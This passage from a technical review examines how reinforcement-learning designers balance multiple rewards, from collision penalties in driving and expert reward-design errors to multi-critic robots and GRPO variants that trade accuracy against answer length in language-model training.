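The left-hand side is the number of successful trips per crash. One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing covers 20 metres in four seconds and that an idle car waits for the full 20-second limit. The totals are then

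S = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, C = −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 and I = −1

so p / (1 − p) = 9.1 / 1.8 ≈ 5.1. Driving beats parking as long as the car manages just over five crossings per collision. Counting the half-crossing before each crash, that is one collision every 110 metres.

The stricter of the two rewards breaks even at about one kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is still 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, which would put those drivers at roughly 2,000 km per collision. For the intersection reward to break even at that rate, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. If an idle car received no penalty for waiting, the break-even point would be 12.6 crossings per collision, so the small time penalty cuts the required safety by more than half.

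These figures depend on guesses about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But better guesses would not close a gap this large.

A reasonable defence of low collision penalties is that, under a heavy penalty, an agent that drives badly correctly learns not to move, and so never gets the practice it needs to improve. The bandit has the same coupling between performance and learning. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, the designer can fix the true penalty as part of the task, train with a lower one at first, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves.

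Someone still has to find the true penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money so that the units match. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. But some outcomes are hard to measure in any unit. If a ride service earns reward for the share of the route it completes, it earns as much by dropping every passenger halfway as by completing half of the trips and cancelling the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the cancellations. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research gave too little attention to reward design.

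### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Trial and error is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers studied the consequences using a small task called Hungry Thirsty.

The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step and lasts until the agent drinks at the water. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so drinking helps only by making eating possible.

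The designer sets a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order, reproduce the score exactly. Designers usually add hints, such as a small reward for not being thirsty, to speed up learning.

Booth and colleagues tried nine values for each of the four numbers, discarded combinations that were obviously wrong, and trained ten Q-learning agents with each of the remaining 5,196 rewards. They then ranked the rewards by the agents' scores and repeated the process with other settings. If the settings made no difference, the rankings would have a correlation of 1. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the step size from 0.25 to 0.05 gave 0.11. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents averaged about 94,000 well-fed steps over all of training at a discount factor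 of 0.8, but about 12,600 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards and four algorithms, the rank correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Over ten runs, the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced an average of 232,055 well-fed steps with DDQN, a deep version of Q-learning, and 107 steps with A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method. In 30 further runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large but much smaller than before, which shows how noisy a ten-run average can be. Noise also pushes rank correlations towards zero, so the rankings are probably more alike than these correlations indicate. The plain score, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both A2C and PPO, another on-policy method.

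Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same task. All had done research with reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course that covered it, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain score, but 97% of the participants added hints.

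Under ideal planning, 25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that specified the wrong task in at least some layouts, and no better learning algorithm could have fixed that.

The most common cause was that participants rated how good each situation is without considering how the ratings add up over time. One participant assigned 1 to having neither need, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though the ratings look sensible.

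A rough calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart. The agent eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, earning 10, then loses 9 walking to the water and earns at most 2.7 walking back. The full cycle earns at most 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while staying by the water earns roughly 0.2 per step.

Many participants also overfitted their rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, because the required margin was only 20,000 steps out of a possible million and the algorithm could differ from the one the participant was using. The proportion of invalid rewards is therefore more worrying.

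A designer can catch some of these mistakes by ranking a few trips by hand and checking whether the reward puts them in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this comparison into a numerical measure, which is only as reliable as the preferences the person states.

### A separate reward for each environment

Tuning is also frustrating because the same weights must work in every environment, and a change that fixes a robot's behaviour in one room may spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment. A program then inferred a common reward from those rewards.

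Their method builds on an idea that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had introduced, which is to treat a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and to interpret it in the context where the designer wrote it. Let θ be the true weights and θᵢ the weights that the designer picks for environment i. Let ξᵢ be the path that the robot takes there when it follows θᵢ. The model assumes that

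P(θᵢ | θ, environment i) ∝ exp(β R(ξᵢ; θ))

where R(ξᵢ; θ) is the true reward of that path and β says how reliable the designer is. In other words, designers usually pick weights that produce good behaviour in the environment in front of them. The program multiplies these probabilities across environments and uses Bayes' rule to get a distribution over θ. The missing constant depends on θ, so the program estimates it by planning paths for many random sets of weights. In a new environment, the robot plans with the average of the distribution.

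If a room has a vase but no people, the weight on keeping away from people can't affect the robot's path there, so the value the designer enters for it doesn't affect the inference. Information about that weight has to come from another room.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 online participants with a grid of different terrains, and on 60 with a simulated seven-joint arm that moved around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted the weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Averaged over the two studies, working on one environment at a time took 51% less time and scored 85% higher for ease of use. It also cut regret, the true reward lost by planning with the wrong weights, by 70% in new environments. Applying the inference step to the jointly designed rewards improved them, but they were still significantly worse, so the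 inference step alone did not explain the gain.

In follow-up studies on a wider range of grids, the method had smaller gains, cutting time by 26% and regret by 44%. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two, the trade-offs were easy with or without the method, and with all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem.

Participants saw the correct path and only had to find weights that reproduced it, which leaves out a driving designer's decision about how much risk to accept. The results also depend on which environments people see. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that picks the next environment for the designer. With simulated designers, it did better than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. In one case, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles looked easy, but the reward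 made the car crash.

### One critic per reward term

When an agent misbehaves, a single value doesn't show which part of the reward is responsible. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) address this by keeping one policy but learning a separate value for each reward term. They started from soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. Their version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per reward term, including the randomness bonus, and updates the policy using the weighted sum of the outputs.

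Every output estimates the value of the same policy, so the weighted values still add up to the value of the scalarised reward, and the objective is unchanged.

However, learning several values is harder than learning one, and a naive version did clearly worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating values. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term made the total too low, so SAC-D takes all its estimates from whichever critic has the lower total. SAC-D also uses CAGrad, a relative of PCGrad that favours whichever term would otherwise improve least. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed SAC on average across eight simulated tasks.

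Without CAGrad, the agent failed badly on Ant, a walking task in which episodes rarely end early. The critic had little data on such endings and made huge errors in predicting them. In a single critic, errors for opposing terms may partly cancel. CAGrad solved the problem but slowed training on one task to 26 steps per second, compared with 174 for SAC.

MacGlashan and colleagues measure the influence of a term by how much the policy's next improvement step would change without it. Write Q₋ᵢ for the weighted sum without term i, ∇ₐ for the gradient with respect to the action, and λ for the step size. Then

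influence of term i = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖ = λ |wᵢ| ‖∇ₐQᵢ‖

The second equality holds because Q and Q₋ᵢ differ by wᵢQᵢ. Influence therefore depends on the weight and on how steeply the term's value changes with the action. A term with a large weight and a large value has no influence if that value is the same for every action, so a designer can't judge a term's importance from its weight alone.

Predicting the value of each reward component separately can help with diagnosis. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the predicted value of landing stayed flat after touchdown when it should have risen. The simulator waited many steps before giving the landing reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so the critic had no information about how close the reward was. The researchers added an input for the time since the craft had stopped moving, and the correlation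 between predicted and actual returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to almost 1. A designer looking only at the total might have spent days adjusting the landing weight instead.

In the same task, the predicted value of crashing was sometimes positive, although crashing can only lose reward. Capping the prediction at zero made the values easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

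In the third example, a two-legged robot had to cross rough ground, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the falling penalty had most of the influence and the predicted value of moving forward was close to zero, because the agent had learned to stand still. The researchers cut the weight on falling to 0.01, then gradually raised it to its normal value of 1 over about a million updates. The robot made significantly more progress early in training. Knox and colleagues had proposed the same remedy for collision penalties, and here the researchers used the influence measure to choose which weight to lower.

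These tools cannot tell a designer what the final weights should be, because the values describe only the current policy.

### Several critics on walking robots

Robotics researchers have adopted separate critics partly because they hope to do less tuning. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) sorts its many reward terms into four groups with one critic each, because a single critic learned poorly and the terms were hard to balance. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, arm movement and the timing of footsteps. *PUMA* (2026), on parkour for four-legged robots, has separate critics for the task, the footholds and the regularisation terms. *GUIDE* (2026), on legged navigation, uses separate critics for sparse task rewards and frequent progress rewards.

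Unlike SAC-D, the training methods for several of these robots, including the twist-tracking robot, divide each group's advantages by their standard deviation before adding the groups together. If a designer multiplies every reward in a group by 30, the advantages and their standard deviation both grow 30-fold, so the policy update stays the same. This removes the need to tune the scale of each group's rewards, but it also changes the objective. A group's effective weight becomes its chosen weight divided by the current standard deviation of its advantages, which shifts during training. If the standard deviation is 10 for the task and 0.1 for style, equal group weights make a unit of style reward count 100 times as much as a unit of task reward.

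*APEX* (Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on tuning. Its robots learn to follow speed commands while imitating an animal's gait, with one critic for style and another for everything else. When the researchers varied the scale of the rewards, agents with two critics kept tracking accurately, while those with one got much worse once the speed rewards dominated. Rescaling alone might explain much of this, since it cancels the kind of change they introduced. The researchers also report that the whole method tolerates 30-fold changes in reward scale, but it includes a second technique that steers early actions towards the demonstrated movement. The designer still had to set nine weights within the two groups of rewards.

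*Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026) compared one critic with two on a humanoid that reached for targets while standing or walking. The two robots made almost the same number of successful reaches when the single-critic robot could control its own fingers, as it had for most of its training. It then needed 8.3 steps per reach while standing. In an earlier test that held the fingers open, it had needed 22.6 steps, compared with 6.5 for the two-critic robot.

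Even the remaining gap may have nothing to do with the critics. Yardımcı compared one training run of each kind, and the runs also differed in their training tasks, update rules and reward weights. The weight on forward speed, for instance, was 2.5 in one and 5 in the other. Other studies have made closer comparisons, including one Yardımcı cites in which replacing a humanoid's three critics with one made its hand less accurate in simulation.

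Separate critics can make an agent less sensitive to the relative scale of its reward groups, but the designer still sets the weights within each group and often between groups. Unlike Ratner and colleagues, neither Sood and colleagues nor Yardımcı measured how long designers spent on tuning.

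## Accuracy against length in language-model training

Language-model developers have the same trouble with reward scales as the designers of walking robots, but many train without any critic. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, which can take thousands of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Long working is slow and expensive. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model, used more than 4,000 tokens in 86% of its attempts at the AIME mathematics competition. Developers therefore often add a reward for brevity to the reward for correct answers. The two goals compete because some problems need long working.

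*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the difficulty to one step in GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation. Several other teams published alternatives within the year, and they disagree with *GDPO* and with each other about what that division does wrong.

### How GRPO scores a group of answers

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer with the rest of its group, which often has between 4 and 16 answers. When there are several goals, a program adds the weighted scores of answer j into a scalarised reward R(j), and the advantage becomes

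A(j) = (R(j) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

The group's mean reward is the baseline, which a critic would otherwise have to learn. Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, and a cap limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose a group has two answers, and each can earn 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short enough. If their totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation (using n − 1) is 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, so an answer that meets both goals is reinforced no more strongly than an answer that meets one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give these advantages, while equal totals give advantages of zero.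 The six possible pairs of totals therefore produce only two outcomes, which Liu and colleagues describe as a collapse of the reward signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights used to combine the rewards. If length counts half as much as correctness, a correct but long answer earns 1 and a short but wrong one earns 0.5. In a group of these two answers, the advantages are again ±0.71, and they would be the same with a length weight of 0.99 or 0.01. Larger groups preserve more information about the weights. But if all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, only length varies and its weight cancels exactly. Sixteen failed attempts at a hard problem therefore train the model to write shorter answers just as strongly with a small length weight as with a large one.

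### Normalising each reward first

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, reverses the order. It normalises each reward Rᵢ within the group and only then adds up the results:

A(j) = Σᵢ wᵢ (Rᵢ(j) − mean of Rᵢ) / (standard deviation of Rᵢ)

A reward that is equal for all the answers adds nothing to their advantages. When two answers have totals of 0 and 1, only one reward varies, and the advantages are still ±0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards vary and each contributes ±0.71, so the advantages are ±1.41. GDPO then normalises the sums again over the whole batch of problems, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some of the researchers' runs failed to converge.

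The order matters only because of the division. Subtracting each reward's mean and then adding the rewards gives the same result as adding them first and subtracting the mean of the total, much as weighting rewards and weighting values are equivalent under a fixed policy. The division changes each reward's effective weight, as it does for the robots with several critics, but here that weight also differs between problems.

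Normalising each reward separately still leaves some ties. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Separate normalisation gives non-zero values for each reward, but one set is the negative of the other, so they cancel when weighted equally. The designer still has to decide whether a long correct answer is better than a short wrong one.

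A simpler fix is to subtract the mean and skip the division, as the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 did for other reasons. Total rewards of 0 and 1 then become −0.5 and 0.5, while totals of 0 and 2 become −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, where a model must call the right software functions with the right arguments. They used one reward of 0 or 1 for the output format and another from −3 to 3 for the correctness of the calls. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 100 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

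| Training method | Calls correct, % | Format correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without GRPO's division, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, but the difference in scale may be enough to explain it. The correctness reward spans six points and the format reward one, so differences in correctness can outweigh differences in format. The division at least amplifies the format reward in groups where correctness is tied.

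### Shorter answers and lost accuracy

For the mathematics experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level problems. Training lasted 500 steps, with 16 answers per problem. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, an answer of at most 4,000 tokens also earned 1, and the two rewards had equal weight. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy on the 2024 AIME, then the percentage of answers that exceeded the token limit.

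| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

In the smallest model's training runs, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. This looks like ray interference, although Liu and colleagues did not test for it. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to decline again and the longest answers became much longer.

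GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but it left each model less accurate on AIME than before training. The size of its lead is also uncertain. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so GDPO's 2.9-point lead with the 7-billion-parameter model is slightly less than one problem, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the mathematics results varied across training runs. Over five benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% before training, 68.3% after GRPO and 68.8% after GDPO. The evidence is stronger for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored higher with GDPO on all five benchmarks and averaged 55.0%, compared with 51.8% with GRPO.

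### Why smaller length weights changed so little

A designer who sees accuracy fall will probably reduce the length weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B. They also tried a conditional reward, which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. The table again gives accuracy on AIME and the share of over-length answers.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
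|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Halving the weight of the ordinary length reward barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and a clear effect appeared only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that the model satisfies the easier goal first, almost regardless of its weight. Accuracy was more responsive, at least under GRPO, where it rose by about three points as the length weight fell. With that weight at 0.25, GRPO was as accurate on AIME as GDPO with equal weights.

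The formulas suggest a further reason. In GRPO, the length weight cancels in every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. In GDPO, a reward that the model almost always earns has a small standard deviation, which inflates the penalty for missing it. Suppose 8 of a group's 16 answers are correct and 15 are short enough, and the one long answer is correct. Correctness contributes +0.97 to that answer's advantage and length contributes −3.75, for a total of −2.78. A short wrong answer gets −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72. GDPO therefore discourages the long correct answer nearly four times as strongly as the short wrong one, while GRPO would give both −0.85. Halving GDPO's length weight still leaves the long correct answer at −0.91, and its advantage turns positive only when the weight drops below about 0.26. The threshold varies by group, but this one fits the experiment well.

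The conditional reward gives 2 for a short correct answer, 1 for a long correct answer, and 0 for any wrong answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. Early in training, correctness dipped only slightly. With GDPO and equal weights, accuracy on AIME reached 57.7%, up from 55.4% before training.

The drawback was a rise in over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The model is no longer rewarded for keeping wrong answers short, so it learns nothing about length from problems it always fails. The conditional reward thus deliberately brings back the bandit's coupling between success and learning, and applies it to the easy goal, length.

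GDPO's lead over GRPO is also largest here, at 4.4 points, with fewer than half as many over-length answers. One would expect the collapse to matter here because, in a group of two, GRPO gives the same advantages of ±0.71 whether a wrong answer is paired with a long correct answer or a short correct one. GDPO doubles the advantages in the second case.

Liu and colleagues add that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the reward is conditional. This holds for GRPO, whose over-length rate rises steadily as the weight falls. With GDPO, however, almost all of the change happens between weights of 1 and 0.75, and lowering the weight further has almost no effect.

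GRPO and GDPO were also used to train DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems with three rewards: the share of tests passed, a conditional length reward, and a reward for code that runs without errors. On four benchmarks, their pass rates were within a percentage point of each other, but GDPO produced fewer over-length answers and fewer bugs on all four. On CodeContests, 15.8% of GDPO's answers were too long and 2.5% had bugs, compared with 19.3% and 3.9% for GRPO.

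### Moving the weights during training

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) mainly addresses the inflated penalty in the group of 16. It argues that once the model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise, and GDPO scales this noise up until it counts as much as the signal from a goal the model is still learning. In one of the paper's examples, fluctuations of 0.05 in a mastered reward become normalised values of 1.41 and reverse the order of two answers.

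Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean). For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, this equals √((1 − p)/p). If 95% of answers are short enough and 50% are correct, the coefficients are 0.23 and 1, so length gets 19% of the weight and correctness gets 81%. SAW can modify either GRPO or GDPO, and it added less than 3% to the time per training step. A method that sets weights by comparing gradients added 159% to 189%.

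The improvements were small. On tool calling, SAW raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Plain GRPO reached 36.3% with the larger model, beating plain GDPO, whereas Liu and colleagues' tool-calling tests ranked GDPO higher. All of these percentages are averages over four evaluations, which do not capture differences between training runs.

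Their training curves also show that the goal that looks simpler may not be learned first. The format reward looks simpler than correctness, but it began to rise quickly only after correctness had levelled off at 25 to 30 steps. One weakness of the coefficient is that it depends on where a reward's zero lies. Adding a constant to every score changes the weights, even though the comparison between answers stays the same. He and colleagues had to shift the correctness reward in this way because it can be negative.

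Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, discount mastered rewards more directly. Let sᵢ be the average of reward i over the batch, as a fraction of its possible range. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO and replaces each weight:

wᵢ becomes wᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^γ

With γ = 0 this is GDPO, and a larger γ shifts more weight to goals with room for improvement. If the whole batch has the same success rates as the group of 16, length counts 21% as much as correctness at γ = 0.75. The long correct answer's advantage, before the final rescaling, then changes from −2.78 to a positive value, so the update now encourages that answer.

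Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO in three mathematics set-ups on five benchmarks each, with one training run per set-up. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The largest gain was from 11.5% to 16.5% on AIME, with a 7-billion-parameter model. SA-MRPO also produced more over-length answers in 10 of the 15, though they never made up more than 1.7% of its answers. The method relies on the designer's idea of a perfect score. If a faulty checker rejects a tenth of all short answers, the length reward can't average more than 0.9, and the method will keep giving weight to an impossible improvement. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be unable to reach the maximum reward.

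A third rule, from *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), shifts weight toward the rewards that are improving fastest. It tracks a running average of each reward and subtracts a small penalty for variability. At regular intervals it multiplies each reward's weight by e^(3q), where q is the latest rise in this adjusted average, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A goal that has stalled far from its maximum therefore loses weight, while SA-MRPO would continue to favour it. In the winner-take-all regions of the two-goal bandit, where the stronger goal improves as the weaker one declines, SPARD's rule would add weight to the stronger goal and worsen the imbalance.

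Zhi and colleagues' results show no such damage. They trained models on everyday requests with eight rewards from a judge model, covering qualities such as correctness and fluency. Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0 with SPARD and 48.5 with fixed equal weights. But SPARD adapts the weights on categories of training data as well as the reward weights. On the five benchmarks for which Zhi and colleagues separate the two effects, the averages work out at 55.9 with fixed weights, 56.5 with only the reward weights adapted, 57.2 with only the data weights adapted, and 58.0 with both. Adapting the reward weights alone therefore added about 0.6 points. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method's lead on these five benchmarks was only 0.2 points. Zhi and colleagues did not compare SPARD with GDPO, so their results are an argument against fixed weights in general.

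### Keeping the total and changing the divisor

Two other methods go back to GRPO's summed reward. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, object that GDPO treats the goals in isolation and keeps their weights fixed. Their method normalises each reward as GDPO does, but then weights it by its standard deviation within the group, so that rewards with more variance count for more. Write dᵢ for that standard deviation and Aᵢ(j) for the normalised reward. Then

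A(j) = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ Aᵢ(j) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ = (R(j) − mean of R) / Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ

The second equality holds because multiplying by dᵢ undoes the earlier division. The numerator is the same as GRPO's, but the divisor is the sum of the separate standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the sum. This divisor is never smaller than GRPO's, so DVAO's advantages are never larger in magnitude. The two are equal when all the rewards rise and fall together, and DVAO makes a smaller update when the rewards conflict.

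*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same numerator but changes the divisor in another way. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward on a large scale dominates it. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on the rewards' scales, and divides by the square root of their sum plus a small constant. Hu and colleagues show that, for any one problem, the reward part of the update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. The method therefore changes how much each problem counts in the batch but, unlike GDPO, keeps the designer's relative weights.

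Both methods bring back the tie that GDPO was designed to break. The table gives the advantage of the better answer in a group of two, before any normalisation over the batch. The first two columns of numbers use equal weights. The last column compares a correct but long answer with a short but wrong one, using a length weight of 0.5.

| Method | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 | Long and correct against short and wrong |
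|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GDPO | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| DVAO | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited only by the small constant |

CorrGRPO's last entry shows a weakness in the method when two rewards are perfectly opposed. The correlations then add up to zero, and only the constant prevents a division by zero. In a larger group, this happens if every answer earns exactly one of the two rewards.

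Both methods did better than GDPO in their inventors' tests, which suggests that ties are not the main problem. On tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, Jiang and colleagues report 63.0% accuracy and 79.2% correct format for DVAO, compared with 60.1% and 68.1% for GDPO and 58.4% and 76.4% for plainly summed rewards.

Hu and colleagues trained models to write code with seven rewards, several of them closely linked, since a program must have valid syntax to compile and must compile to run. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of 228 test problems when trained with CorrGRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 15.8% with GRPO. The programs it wrote after CorrGRPO training ran without errors 80.7% of the time, slightly less often than the 84.2% with GDPO. They compared CorrGRPO with GDPO only on coding.

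The mathematics results for DVAO are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 25.8% before any training, and its average accuracy after training was 42.2% with DVAO, 39.0% with summed rewards and 13.4% with GDPO. Jiang and colleagues also ran GDPO's separate normalisation without its final step over the batch, which gave 38.8%. Because the advantages in a batch already average zero, the final step only divides them all by one number. GDPO's drop below the untrained model therefore looks like a failure of that step or of the training settings, and is only weak evidence against separate normalisation. It is fairer to compare DVAO with the version that reached 38.8%.

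### Several methods in one test

Wang and colleagues ran many of these methods in the same set-up. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for correctness and brevity, with a length reward that fell to zero at 2,048 tokens, and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The ± figures are standard deviations over two or three training runs.

| Method | Average accuracy, % | Average length, tokens |
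|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 ± 1.0 | 487 |
| DVAO | 40.0 ± 2.2 | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4 ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 ± 2.1 | 856 |

GDPO performs far better than GRPO here, with answers little more than half as long. This is the best support for GDPO from an outside group. DVAO performs slightly worse than GDPO, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues found, but the difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

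SAW and SA-MRPO are the most accurate, but their answers are about 75% longer than GDPO's. Part of their gain may come from allowing longer answers, which a designer could also try to achieve by lowering the length weight. SAW and SA-MRPO can be compared directly because their answers are almost the same length. SA-MRPO leads by 2.5 points, but with so few runs that is suggestive at best. It is also Wang and colleagues' own method, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

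### A separate gradient for each reward

All the methods described so far produce one advantage per answer. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a separate policy gradient for each reward and combines the gradients. Adding the gradients would give almost the same update as adding the advantages, so any benefit has to come from adjusting them before adding them.

When two gradients conflict, ORPG uses projection to remove the conflict. It follows PCGrad's rule and changes both gradients if the goals have equal priority. If one goal has priority, as correctness does over brevity, ORPG changes only the other goal's gradient, as Munn and colleagues did with movement penalties in robots. When the gradients agree, PCGrad leaves them unchanged, but ORPG reduces the difference in their sizes. It computes a second version of the gradients' sum, in which a size ratio of 9 to 1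 becomes 3 to 1, and moves the update's direction towards it. The direction moves further when the gradients agree more closely, but the size of the update stays the same.

Fang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, removed parts of the method in turn, and found that adjusting the sizes mattered most. Separate scoring models rated the answers.

| Combination of the two gradients | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
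|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Size adjustment only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both (ORPG) | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Projection alone achieved almost nothing, because the gradients did not conflict during most of training, even though the two goals are usually described as being in tension. Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts at all in the two versions without size adjustment. The imbalance in gradient size, however, did hurt performance. GDPO, with scores of 5.17 and 6.44, did worse than the plain sum of separate gradients.

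On mathematics, ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy over five benchmarks, about one point above the original model. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO, which filters out conflicting advantages, scored between 59.3% and 60.7%, all below the original model. But ORPG shortened the original model's answers by only 19%, to an average of 2,554 tokens, compared with 1,392 for GDPO.

The comparison also changes the length reward along with the training method. In ORPG, the length signal applies only among the correct answers to a problem, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short. The other methods used an unconditional length reward. Liu and colleagues had already gained 4.6 points on AIME by making GDPO's length reward conditional, without separate gradients, but Fang and colleagues did not test that version of GDPO. On their combined score for accuracy and length, calculated at limits of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192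 tokens, ORPG's lead is much narrower, at 0.523 compared with 0.513 for GD²PO and 0.493 for the untrained model.

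## Modules that each assume they are in charge

The training methods for language models combined the rewards in different ways, but each produced a single policy for a single set of weights. A modular agent waits to combine its objectives until it chooses an action. Russell and Zimdars (2003) described the simplest form in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where an arbitrator picks the action with the largest sum of the modules' Q-values.

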